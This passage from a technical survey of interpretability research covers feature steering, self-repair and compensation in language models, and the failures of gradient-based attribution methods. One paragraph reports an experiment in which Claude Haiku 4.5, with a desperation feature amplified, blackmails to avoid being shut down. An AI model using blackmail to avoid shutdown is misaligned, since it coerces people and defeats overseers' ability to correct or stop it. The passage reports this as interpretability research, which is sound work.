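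The same study contains a real example of cancelling paths. One feature is active on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Position information also reaches the feature through attention, which almost exactly offsets the direct route. For every unit that one added, the other subtracted 0.993 on average, and this relationship accounted for 91% of the variation. Because the two inputs add up to a roughly constant amount, someone who examined only the direct weights would wrongly conclude that position determines when the feature is active. The net effect is the better measure here.

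Weights can also help predict whether steering a feature will have an effect. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that both respond to the word "green" and directly promote similar tokens. When a model had to name the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed its answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The researchers then examined which later features each one connects to, weighting connections by how often the features are active together. The second feature connects mainly to features for numerical colour codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue, so the original null result depended on the question.

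To test whether this works more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
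|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Texts and tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts and later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Direct logit attribution measures which tokens a feature directly promotes, and this information hardly improved the ranking. Connections to later features helped more, which makes sense if most of a feature's influence passes through other parts of the model. This is weak evidence, because there were only ten groups and the best score was still well above 0, and Anthropic presents it as preliminary.

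The researchers also tried the approach on several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a test in which the model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Amplifying one feature, which connected to later features about acting on desperation, made the model blackmail. Amplifying the others, which connected to features about discussing desperation, had no effect. This supports the prediction about steering, but Haiku normally refused in this test, so the result does not show that the first feature was affecting its ordinary answer.

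## Redundancy and compensation in language models

The first known example of a language model compensating for missing parts came from a task that Wang and colleagues call indirect object identification (IOI). In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject, Mary is the indirect object, and the correct next word is "Mary". GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

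### Name movers and their backups

A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the repeated one and outputting the other. In GPT-2 small, early heads detect the repetition, and four types of later head use that information.

| Type of head | Number | Role on an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name movers | 3 | attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
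| Negative name movers | 2 | attend to the same name and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | contribute little until the name movers are missing |

To check that the name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated from the weights what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the negative name movers' output, those heads copied the name 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

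Most types of head had several copies, so Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to see whether they had overlooked any others. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching on the altered model and selected the eight heads that now had the largest direct effects. On ordinary prompts, four of these backup heads already behaved much like name movers, two attended to both names equally and copied both, and two copied the repeated name. Anyone relying on the ablation alone would have concluded that the three heads with the largest positive direct effects hardly mattered.

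In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups at their ordinary outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had helped preserve the answer. This further fall was only about half of the 1.11 increase in the backups' direct contribution, which suggests that other parts of the model made up some of the difference in turn.

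The real backups already contributed 0.57 on the ordinary run, unlike the standby part v in case D, which was idle. Removing them together with the name movers did 1.9 times the total damage of the individual removals. The effects of these heads therefore depend on one another, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found when they re-analysed the task.

Any large disturbance might change what later heads do, so Gong and colleagues checked whether the response was specific to the name movers. They ranked the remaining heads by how much the effect of removing each one grew after the first removal. When they removed the name movers first, a known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. They then repeated the test with 16 other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage. For these sets, the average was 40%, no better than chance.

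GPT-2 small also continued to perform well when Wang and colleagues removed any single MLP after the first, but it could no longer do the task when they removed all of them. This could mean that the MLPs duplicate one another, or only that many small losses add up.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a much larger model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For most layers, removing the layer did less harm than the loss of its direct contribution to the output would do alone. They had expected it to do at least as much, because later layers would also be missing an input.

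To find out why, they recorded every layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit before and after each removal. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Several late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the token the model is about to predict, also lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that token was removed.

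Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers. The later layers' response was most closely related to the removed layer's direct effect at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variation. Almost all of the response to removing that layer came from MLPs that erased less, whereas attention layers contributed more when earlier layers were removed. The first layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect on the logits, so a measure based on direct effects could not show whether anything compensated for removing them.

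### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues had guessed that negative name movers help the model hedge its predictions. McDougall and colleagues studied one of them, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, on ordinary web text and found a more specific role, which they named copy suppression. Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier layers predict that "love" will come next, because it has already appeared.
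2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the weights imply that when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. McDougall and colleagues then removed all of the head's output except the part that lowers the logit of an attended token, and they kept that part only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. The remaining output accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence.

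Like w in case B, head 10.7 subtracts less when the earlier heads are missing. McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers, added up the resulting changes in later components' direct contributions, and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total. The negative heads also compensate for each other. If head 10.7 is missing, the token it would have suppressed remains a strong prediction, and the other negative head, 11.10, suppresses it more.

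### Self-repair on ordinary text

These findings came from narrow sets of prompts or from removing whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads on the kind of text that models are trained on. Their measure compares the actual change in the right token's logit with the change expected if no later part had responded:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

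If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In both cases B and D, removing u gives a self-repair of 0 − (−3) = 3, so the measure gives the size of the response but doesn't show whether a part stopped subtracting or started adding.

They tested each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens by replacing its output with its output on unrelated text, then repeated this on other models, including GPT-2 and Llama. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the lost effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Some heads with large direct effects showed no clear relationship between the direct effect and the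 change in the logit.

Part of the repair came from the final rescaling of the residual stream, called normalisation, which divides the stream by a factor S proportional to its length. If S becomes S′ after an ablation and nothing else responds, then:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

A head that supports the prediction usually writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The network then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every remaining contribution. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio of the old divisor to the new one, S/S′, is 1.02. Rescaling the original logit adds 0.30, and removing the head's rescaled contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rescaling therefore offsets more than half of the expected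 drop, even though no other head or MLP has changed its output.

For one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across models, Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this estimate as rough because dividing by small direct effects produces extreme percentages, which they had to cap.

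Some of the remaining repair came from neurons in the last MLP. Many of the most responsive neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, where each layer has 11,008 neurons, the single most responsive neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the selected cases. The neurons that responded varied with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

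### The dose law

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that much of this apparent disorder comes from the ablations themselves. An ordinary ablation removes an uncontrolled amount of a signal, and sometimes reverses or strengthens it. They instead set the signal to chosen levels and record how later units respond.

In one study, researchers gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single fact, and asked whether each statement was true. They then looked in each model for the neurons that carried its verdict, which they called the core. The core was one neuron in Llama-3-8B and two each in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Replacing the core's activations with those from the opposite statement removed between 52.7% and 56.6% of the margin between the right and wrong answers, depending on the model.

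The dose describes how much of the original signal the core still carries:

core activation = midpoint + dose × (ordinary activation − midpoint)

The midpoint is halfway between the core's activations on the two statements. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. The midpoint is 3, and the doses for the true statement are:

| Dose | Core activation | Meaning |
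|---|---|---|
| +1 | 5 | ordinary run |
| +½ | 4 | half the signal |
| 0 | 3 | no difference between true and false |
| −1 | 1 | the false statement's value |
| −1.5 | 0 | zero ablation |

In this example, setting the neuron to 0 is a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which goes beyond swapping the two values, and a dose of +1.5 on the false statement, where the ordinary activation is 1. Zero ablation therefore reverses the signal on the true statement and strengthens it on the false one. Mean ablation gives an average dose of zero if the dataset contains equal numbers of true and false statements, but on a single pair the dose reached a magnitude of 5.1. Resampling from a similar dataset gives a dose near +1 if the replacement comes from a statement of the same kind and near −1 if it comes from the opposite kind.

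To measure a later unit's contribution at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues replaced its activation with the one it has on the opposite statement and recorded how far the margin fell. They describe the results by the straight line introduced with cases B and D:

contribution = own + gain × dose

One Qwen neuron had an own contribution of −1.78 on true statements and a gain of −1.16, so its total contribution is −2.94 at a dose of 1 and −1.78 at a dose of 0. Removing the core's signal therefore raises the neuron's contribution by 1.16, which a deletion experiment would record as repair. But the contribution counts against the right answer at both doses. The neuron was already opposing the core before the ablation, and the ablation reduced that opposition.

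Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative gain a counterweight and one with a positive gain a relay. They tested 81 later units and describe 68 as following the law, meaning that their gains were reliably different from zero. Of these 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had gains indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off.

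The count of 68 is better evidence that the units respond to the core than that they respond linearly, because the statistical test concerned only the gain. The evidence for linearity comes from the intermediate doses of +½ and −½, where lines fitted at +1, 0 and −1 accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A slight curve predicted these contributions more accurately, so the response is smooth and close to linear, but not exactly so. Beyond a dose of −1, the response flattens and the law no longer applies.

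Units whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have larger gains, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The alignment did not predict whether a gain was positive or negative, and it was about as closely related to a unit's contribution on the ordinary run as to its gain.

### The dose law on the IOI heads

To test the method on a circuit they had not chosen themselves, Ahmad and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The core was two of the three name movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9, and the two names were swapped between the prompts in each pair. Ten of the known IOI heads are in later layers, where they can respond to the core. Seven of the ten fit the law, and all seven were counterweights: five backups, head 10.7 and even the third name mover, head 10.0.

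Two of the other three heads, both backups, hardly responded. The third, negative head 11.10, had a curved response. Much of the core's influence on head 11.10 passes through head 10.7, which was also changing. When the researchers controlled head 10.7 along with the core, head 11.10's response became nearly straight and its gain almost quadrupled.

A negative gain means something different for a backup than for a negative name mover. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, lowers the right name's logit on the ordinary run, so its response is naturally described as reduced opposition. The name movers hold back a backup with a negative gain, but that backup need not lower the right name's logit itself. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the backups as a group already raised that logit before any name movers were removed. The response of such a backup is still graded, and Gong and colleagues likewise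 found that the backups' contribution grew step by step as they removed more name movers.

The share of the repair that each type of head seems to perform depends on the design of the experiment. The gain of head 10.7 was −0.89, nearly three times the gains of the five backups combined, but in McDougall and colleagues' experiment the two negative heads together supplied only 39% of the repair. One study exchanged names and measured total effects, while the other deleted the name movers and added up direct effects. Two of the eight backups are also in layer 9, where a change to the core could not reach them.

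### One explanation or several

The dose law may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, so the strength and sign of the remaining signal probably varied between replacements. A unit with a constant gain would then have appeared to respond erratically.

The law describes how a given unit responds on one task, so it is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's finding that different neurons respond on different prompts. The two studies also disagree about how much normalisation contributes. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to it, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate of around 30%. Their intervention moved the core to another natural value instead of deleting its output, so it may have shortened the residual stream less. Gong and colleagues deleted the name movers, and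 when they kept the normalisation factor at its ordinary value, the backups still showed about 80% of the growth in their effects. Normalisation can thus be a major cause of repair in some experiments and a minor one in others.

Ahmad and colleagues tested only units whose weights directly promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" or "lie", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not generalise to other units. They also gave all four large models the same true-or-false task and measured only one answer token. There is strong evidence that many compensating units were responding to the core before any ablation, but weaker evidence that this accounts for all self-repair, especially on ordinary text, where no pair of prompts defines a natural dose.

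### Redundancy among learned features

The experiments above removed heads, layers and neurons. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested features instead. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on GPT-2 small's activations, taken just before the heads of layer 9 at the last token of each of 2,000 IOI prompts. For each of the 16 names in the prompts, at least one feature was strongly active when that name was the right answer and much less active when it was the repeated name.

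Ablating one of these features lowered the logit difference by about 0.7 on prompts where its name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Munigety then ablated the most selective features together:

| Features removed | Average logit difference | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

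Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer without being necessary for it, because the network has redundant pathways. The model clearly had enough name information left to answer correctly. But the test is weaker evidence of redundancy among the fifteen features than the table suggests. The ten most selective features represent ten different names, and if the other five follow the same pattern, each prompt lost only about one feature for its own answer. Removing all fifteen would then be closer to running fifteen separate tests than to removing fifteen copies of the same information. Accuracy also does not capture most of the change, since it stayed the same while the logit difference fell from 3.60 to 3.33.

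Across the ten features, those that were more selective for their name tended to have smaller effects when removed (correlation −0.56), though ten features are too few to establish a general rule. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the answer as when Sid was the repeated name, and removing it lowered the logit difference on Sid's prompts by 0.34. The feature for "Jane" was only 19 times as active, but removing it lowered the logit difference on Jane's prompts by 1.16.

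A feature's effect also changed with the wording of the prompt. Munigety rewrote the sentences in the form "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a drink to". The features remained active, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42, while the main heads' effects barely changed. Other features may carry more of the name information in the new sentences, or the autoencoder, which was trained on only one sentence pattern, may describe the new activations less well, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

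Removing other features can reduce accuracy much more. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), researchers jointly removed small sets of features selected for their role in tasks set by examples in the prompt. In one case, removing nine selected features lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Across tasks and types of autoencoder, removing the selected features lowered accuracy by 4 to 82 percentage points. The 98% in Munigety's study is therefore a result for one set of features, not a typical level of redundancy.

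The autoencoder itself can produce features that seem redundant. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes feature sharding, in which several features write nearly the same direction but are active in different contexts. For example, an autoencoder might learn one feature for colour in sentences with gendered language and another for colour elsewhere. In one such pair, the features were active 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Case C requires both parts to be present at once, so these features do not fit it on most inputs. Ablating one feature removes the colour direction only in the contexts where that feature is active, so the result understates how much the network uses that direction overall.

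### Why training would produce compensation

There is no obvious reason for training to produce compensation, because a model in ordinary use never loses an attention head. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. McGrath and colleagues then found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation, although it may still strengthen the effect in GPT-2. They conjectured that "natural dropout" is responsible instead. Training updates may occasionally damage a component, and a network that tolerates the damage would then have an advantage.

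Backups may also have other functions. Wang and colleagues thought it unlikely that training would select perfectly redundant parts, and more likely that parts would look redundant on a narrow set of prompts. In support of this, Rushing and Nanda observed some of the backup heads moving names on more general text. Such a head would be useful on that text and would look redundant only to a researcher studying IOI prompts.

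Rushing and Nanda also discuss the broader iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer updates the residual stream to improve the model's prediction. Under this hypothesis, an early component writes a signal that a name needs copying, the first head able to copy it does so, and that head's output marks the task as complete for later heads. If that head is missing, the signal remains and a later head responds to it. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began copying names. They also found heads that contribute less when their own output is added to their input, as one would expect if the output marks a task as complete.

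The hypothesis does not fit every head. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that induction heads and the previous-token heads that feed them were not repaired. They suggest that some tasks may be too basic, or too complex, for several layers to attempt in turn.

Suppression is easier to explain because it can help on ordinary text. Training heavily penalizes a language model for being confident and wrong, so a head that restrains confident predictions could reduce the average loss. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 reduces GPT-2 small's overconfidence, while most other heads increase it. They also report that removing the head's direct effect moves the model from overconfident to underconfident, which is hard to reconcile with the first finding.

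McDougall and colleagues offer a second possible explanation. Most words become more likely once they have appeared, so early heads may learn to copy words too readily, and negative heads may form to correct them. The two explanations are compatible, but no direct evidence from training supports either. One test would be to check whether negative heads appear at the same time as the copying heads they suppress, using copies of a model saved at different stages of training.

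If Ahmad and colleagues are right that ablating one component releases others it had restrained, the response of those components would be a side effect of how they interact in normal operation, and training would not have needed to prepare the network for missing parts. Normalisation also compensates as a side effect. Developers include it to keep training stable, but it offsets some of a deleted head's effect because the deletion reduces the norm of the residual stream.

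## Why gradient-based attribution misses effects

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of activation patching. A component's score can be close to zero even though replacing the component would change the output, because the gradient at its current value is too small to predict the change. A score near zero can also be accurate, because replacing the component by itself changes nothing.

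In cases B, C and D, zero is the correct score for u because another part offsets it, duplicates it or takes over from it. A more accurate estimate would therefore not reveal u. The partial version of case C, where the limit is 4, produces an estimation error instead. Removing u lowers the output by 1, but the score is 0 because u + v is well above the limit, where the slope is zero.

Most proposed corrections bring the score closer to the exact effect of patching one part. They can fix the partial version of case C, but not the original version.

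### Saturation

A function is saturated where its curve is almost flat, and attention is prone to this. A head multiplies a query vector from the current position by a key vector from each earlier position to get a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Once one position has nearly all the weight, small changes in its score barely change the weights.

Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and a is the score of "Mary" minus the score of the other word. The weight on "Mary" is then 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). Let the head add 4 times this weight to the logit difference, and let patching the key lower a from 6 to −2:

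| | Clean key | Patched key | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score difference a | 6 | −2 | −8 |
| Weight on "Mary" | 0.998 | 0.119 | −0.878 |
| Contribution to the logit difference | 3.99 | 0.48 | −3.51 |

At a = 6, the contribution rises by about 0.0099 for each unit of a. Attribution patching multiplies this slope by −8 and predicts a change of −0.08, which is about 45 times smaller than the actual change.

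Kramár and colleagues found many such errors in the language model Pythia-12B. Many of the attention components that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention weights considerably. As recently as 2026, *Beyond Patching* described a locally flat loss as a known cause of underestimated effects.

Using the slope from the steep part of the same curve overestimates the effect. If a rises from 0 to 8, the weight goes from 0.5 to almost 1, so the contribution rises by 2, but the slope at 0 predicts a rise of 8. Syed and colleagues found this pattern for a connection in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. As they moved the activation towards its corrupted value, each further step had less effect, so the initial slope overestimated the total.

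Attribution patching can also give every part a score of zero because of the choice of metric. For example, the KL divergence from the ordinary run is never negative and is zero on that run, so it is at its minimum there and a gradient taken at that point is zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using task-specific metrics, such as the logit difference.

### Cancelling gradients

Gradient-based attribution can also give a part far too low a score even when none of its routes to the output is saturated. The gradient adds up the slopes along all those routes. If a positive and a negative route nearly cancel, a small error in estimating either one's effect can be as large as their combined effect.

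Take a partial version of case B in which w = −0.9u. Removing u has a direct effect of −3 and an indirect effect of +2.7, so the total effect is −0.3. In a real network, the indirect route usually passes through nonlinear functions, so its slope will not predict its effect exactly. The table shows the result if the direct estimate is exact but the indirect one is too large:

| Error in the indirect estimate | Direct | Indirect | Estimated total |
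|---|---|---|---|
| none | −3 | +2.70 | −0.30 |
| 10% | −3 | +2.97 | −0.03 |
| 15% | −3 | +3.105 | +0.105 |

A 10% error in one route makes the estimate ten times too small, and a 15% error reverses its sign. If the routes cancelled exactly, the true total would be zero, and such an error would give u a small nonzero score.

### Recomputed attention and GradDrop

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues proposed AtP\*, a method that combines a fix for each problem. For saturated attention, AtP\* inserts the corrupted query or key and computes the new attention weights exactly, instead of approximating the softmax with a slope. It then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of the output with respect to those weights. In the example above, the weight changes by −0.878 and the contribution rises by 4 per unit of weight, so the new estimate is −3.51, which matches the true effect.

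This recomputation takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together. Keys need a shortcut because each key affects the attention of every later position, and the compute for a direct calculation would grow with the cube of the prompt's length. Changing one score leaves the other positions' weights in the same proportions to each other, so the shortcut's compute grows only with the square. On a prompt about cities and countries, the recomputation accounted for most of the improvement in Pythia-12B's attention parts.

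The remedy for cancelling gradients is GradDrop. It blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, so that the layer cannot offset what an earlier part does:

1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts as usual.
2. Choose a layer and, in the backward pass, set the gradient through that layer's output to zero. This is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its clean value.
3. Calculate the attribution score of every part with this modified gradient.
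4. Repeat for each of the L layers, add up the absolute scores for each part, and divide by L − 1.

The divisor is L − 1 because a part's score is always zero when its own layer is blocked. A part whose effect goes straight to the output therefore keeps its ordinary score.

Suppose case B is a network of three layers, with u in the first and w in the second. The calculation for u is:

| Blocked layer | Direct route | Route through w | Absolute score of u |
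|---|---|---|---|
| 1, contains u | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, contains w | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | +3 | −3 | 0 |

Blocking the layer with w recovers u's direct effect of 3, and the score is 3/2 = 1.5. In a network with 31 layers, the same effect would be divided by 30, so u would score only 0.1. A score of 0.1 distinguishes u from a part with no effect, but ranks it far below an ordinary part that adds 3.

GradDrop gives u the same score in case D, because blocking the gradient through v's layer prevents v from taking over. It does not help in case C. Blocking v's gradient leaves v's value at 3, so u + v is still above the limit and the slope with respect to u is still zero.

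GradDrop can recover u in case B, but Kramár and colleagues designed it to correct estimation errors. Patching u afterwards would not change the output, so u would drop out again. GradDrop is more useful in the partial version, where the true effect is −0.3. With 31 layers and the 10% error above, it raises u's score from 0.03 to about 0.13, which gives u a better chance of reaching the patching stage.

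Of the three worst misses that GradDrop corrected, two were neurons whose direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, a sign of cancellation. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. If the direct and total effects have the same sign, a ratio of 12.2 means that later parts of the model offset 11.2 of every 12.2 units of direct effect, so a 9% error in the indirect estimate would be enough to erase the score. At a ratio of 5.35, the error would have to be 23%. The third neuron had no direct effect, so direct and indirect effects cannot have cancelled there, although two indirect effects might have cancelled each other.

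These three neurons come from one pair of prompts, which asked what countries Barcelona and Beijing are in. Over a larger set of prompts, cancellation tended to affect different parts of the model on different prompts, so averaging already reduced the problem and GradDrop helped less. GradDrop also requires L extra backward passes, or (L + 1)/2 if the software reuses intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full method for single pairs of prompts. For larger sets, they recommend only the attention correction, or plain attribution patching for neurons.

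### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a path. In the notation of Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, x is the input, x′ is a baseline and i is one entry of the input:

score of i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂y/∂xᵢ on the straight line from x′ to x

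The scores of all the entries add up to the difference between the outputs at x and at the baseline. Sarpong and Commey call this property completeness.

In case C, suppose u and v both start at a baseline of zero and rise together. Halfway along the path, each is 1.5 and their sum reaches the limit of 3. The slope from u to the output is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5 and u scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Likewise, v scores 1.5, and the two scores add up to the 3 that the pair contributes.

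This result depends on moving both u and v. If v stays at 3 while u rises from 0 to 3, their sum goes from 3 to 6 and the slope is zero throughout, so u scores 0. Integrating the gradient along the path of a single patch gives the exact effect of that patch, even when that effect is zero. This would correct the score for the saturated attention head, which becomes 3.51, but not for case C.

In cases B and D, u scores 0 even though the path starts from zero, because the later part responds to u at every point and keeps the output constant. Completeness requires u's score to be 0 when u is the only input and the output is the same at both ends of the path. A researcher could instead treat u and the later part as separate inputs, so that neither responds to the other. In case B, u would then score +3 and w would score −3, which are the direct effects from path patching.

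For circuits, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) combined the idea with attribution patching of connections. It blends the clean and corrupted inputs in several proportions and averages the resulting gradients. This also solves the problem with KL divergence, because the gradient is not zero on a blended input. However, much of a straight path can still lie in flat regions, as in case C. *EAP-GP* (2025) therefore adapts the path to the model to avoid regions where the gradient is nearly zero.

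Other methods replace the gradient with rules for passing credit backwards. In layer-wise relevance propagation, each layer divides the credit it receives among its inputs without changing the total. DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, replaces each slope with a ratio of changes from a baseline. In case C, the output rises by 3 when u + v rises by 6, so the ratio is 0.5 and u again scores 1.5. DeepLIFT also has a rule that treats positive and negative inputs to a neuron separately, for cases where opposing inputs mask each other's effects in a nonlinear function. This rule doesn't help in case B, where the two routes from u are linear and add up to zero, so u still scores 0.

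### Gradients that approximate joint removal

Attention can also produce true zeros like the one in case C. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* gives an example with three positions that have attention weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. Removing either of the first two scores moves its weight to the other of those two positions, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Removing both moves all the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

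The paper calls this attention self-repair and proves that the gradient becomes small whenever it occurs. Let sⱼ be the attention weight on position j, and let gⱼ be how much the model's output rises per unit of that weight. Then:

slope for score j = sⱼ × sum over other positions k of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

For the first position, the second position's term is zero because g is 1 at both positions, and the third position's term is zero because its weight is zero. Recomputing the softmax exactly, as AtP\* does, also gives zero, because a 0.5 fall in one weight cancels a 0.5 rise in the other.

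The proposed remedy, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), flattens the attention weights during the backward pass only. If the weights became 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, for example, the slope for the first position would be 0.4 × 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.08 instead of zero. GIM is meant to approximate the effect of removing several attention scores together, so it can give a nonzero attribution even when removing one score alone has no effect. A more accurate estimate of single removal would still give zero in that case. The flattening was chosen by experiment and not derived from joint removal, so the size of the attribution has no exact meaning.

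GIM also corrects a case of double counting. Suppose an attention score is the product of a query 4x and a key 5x, with x = 3. The score is 12 × 15 = 180, and setting x to zero removes all 180. But the gradient-based estimate is 360, because it adds an effect of 180 through the query, with the key held fixed, to an effect of 180 through the key, with the query held fixed. GIM halves this estimate to 180. It also holds the network's normalisation factors fixed, so that rescaling cannot make up for a missing part.

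### Second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, returned to the effect of a single patch and asked how to estimate it more accurately. If a patch changes an activation by δ, the change in the output is:

change = slope × δ + ½ × curvature × δ² + remainder

Attribution patching uses only the first-order term of the Taylor expansion, and Zhang and Wang add the second-order term, which accounts for curvature. For an activation with many entries, the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, but software can calculate the required term with one additional backward pass, without building the matrix.

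In the saturated attention head, the first term is −0.08 and the second is −0.31. The corrected estimate of −0.39 is better but still far from −3.51, because the curvature at a = 6 gives little information about the curve near zero. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the patch into several steps and recalculate both terms at the start of each. With five steps, the estimate for the attention head is −3.68, an error of 5%.

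One paper argues that most of the error in gradient-based attribution comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not from the function nearest to the patched part. In three families of models, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the local curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than not correcting them.

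They tested models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For each prompt, they took the five parts with the largest true effects, averaged the errors in their estimates, and expressed the result as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table gives some of these errors. "Names" is the John-and-Mary task, and "facts" is completing factual statements in which a random token has replaced one word.

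| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 54.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | 89.5% |

The five-step correction removed most of the error on names in GPT-2 and Llama, but little of it on facts. In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single step more than doubled the error. Where Zhang and Wang could run integrated gradients one head at a time, it was about as accurate as the five-step correction, but in the 8-billion-parameter model it would have taken around 25 days of GPU time per task.

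GIM had larger errors than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, but this does not show that GIM fails at its purpose. GIM approximates joint removal, so its estimates should differ from the effects of single patches wherever parts are redundant. Zhang and Wang accept that GIM has a different target.

The table below shows the results of applying the methods to the small cases. A positive score is a prediction that removing or patching the part will lower the output. GradDrop's scores are calculated assuming a three-layer network.

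| Method | Saturated attention head | u in case B | u in case C | u in case D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of one part | 3.51 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention recomputed | 3.51 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GradDrop alone | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
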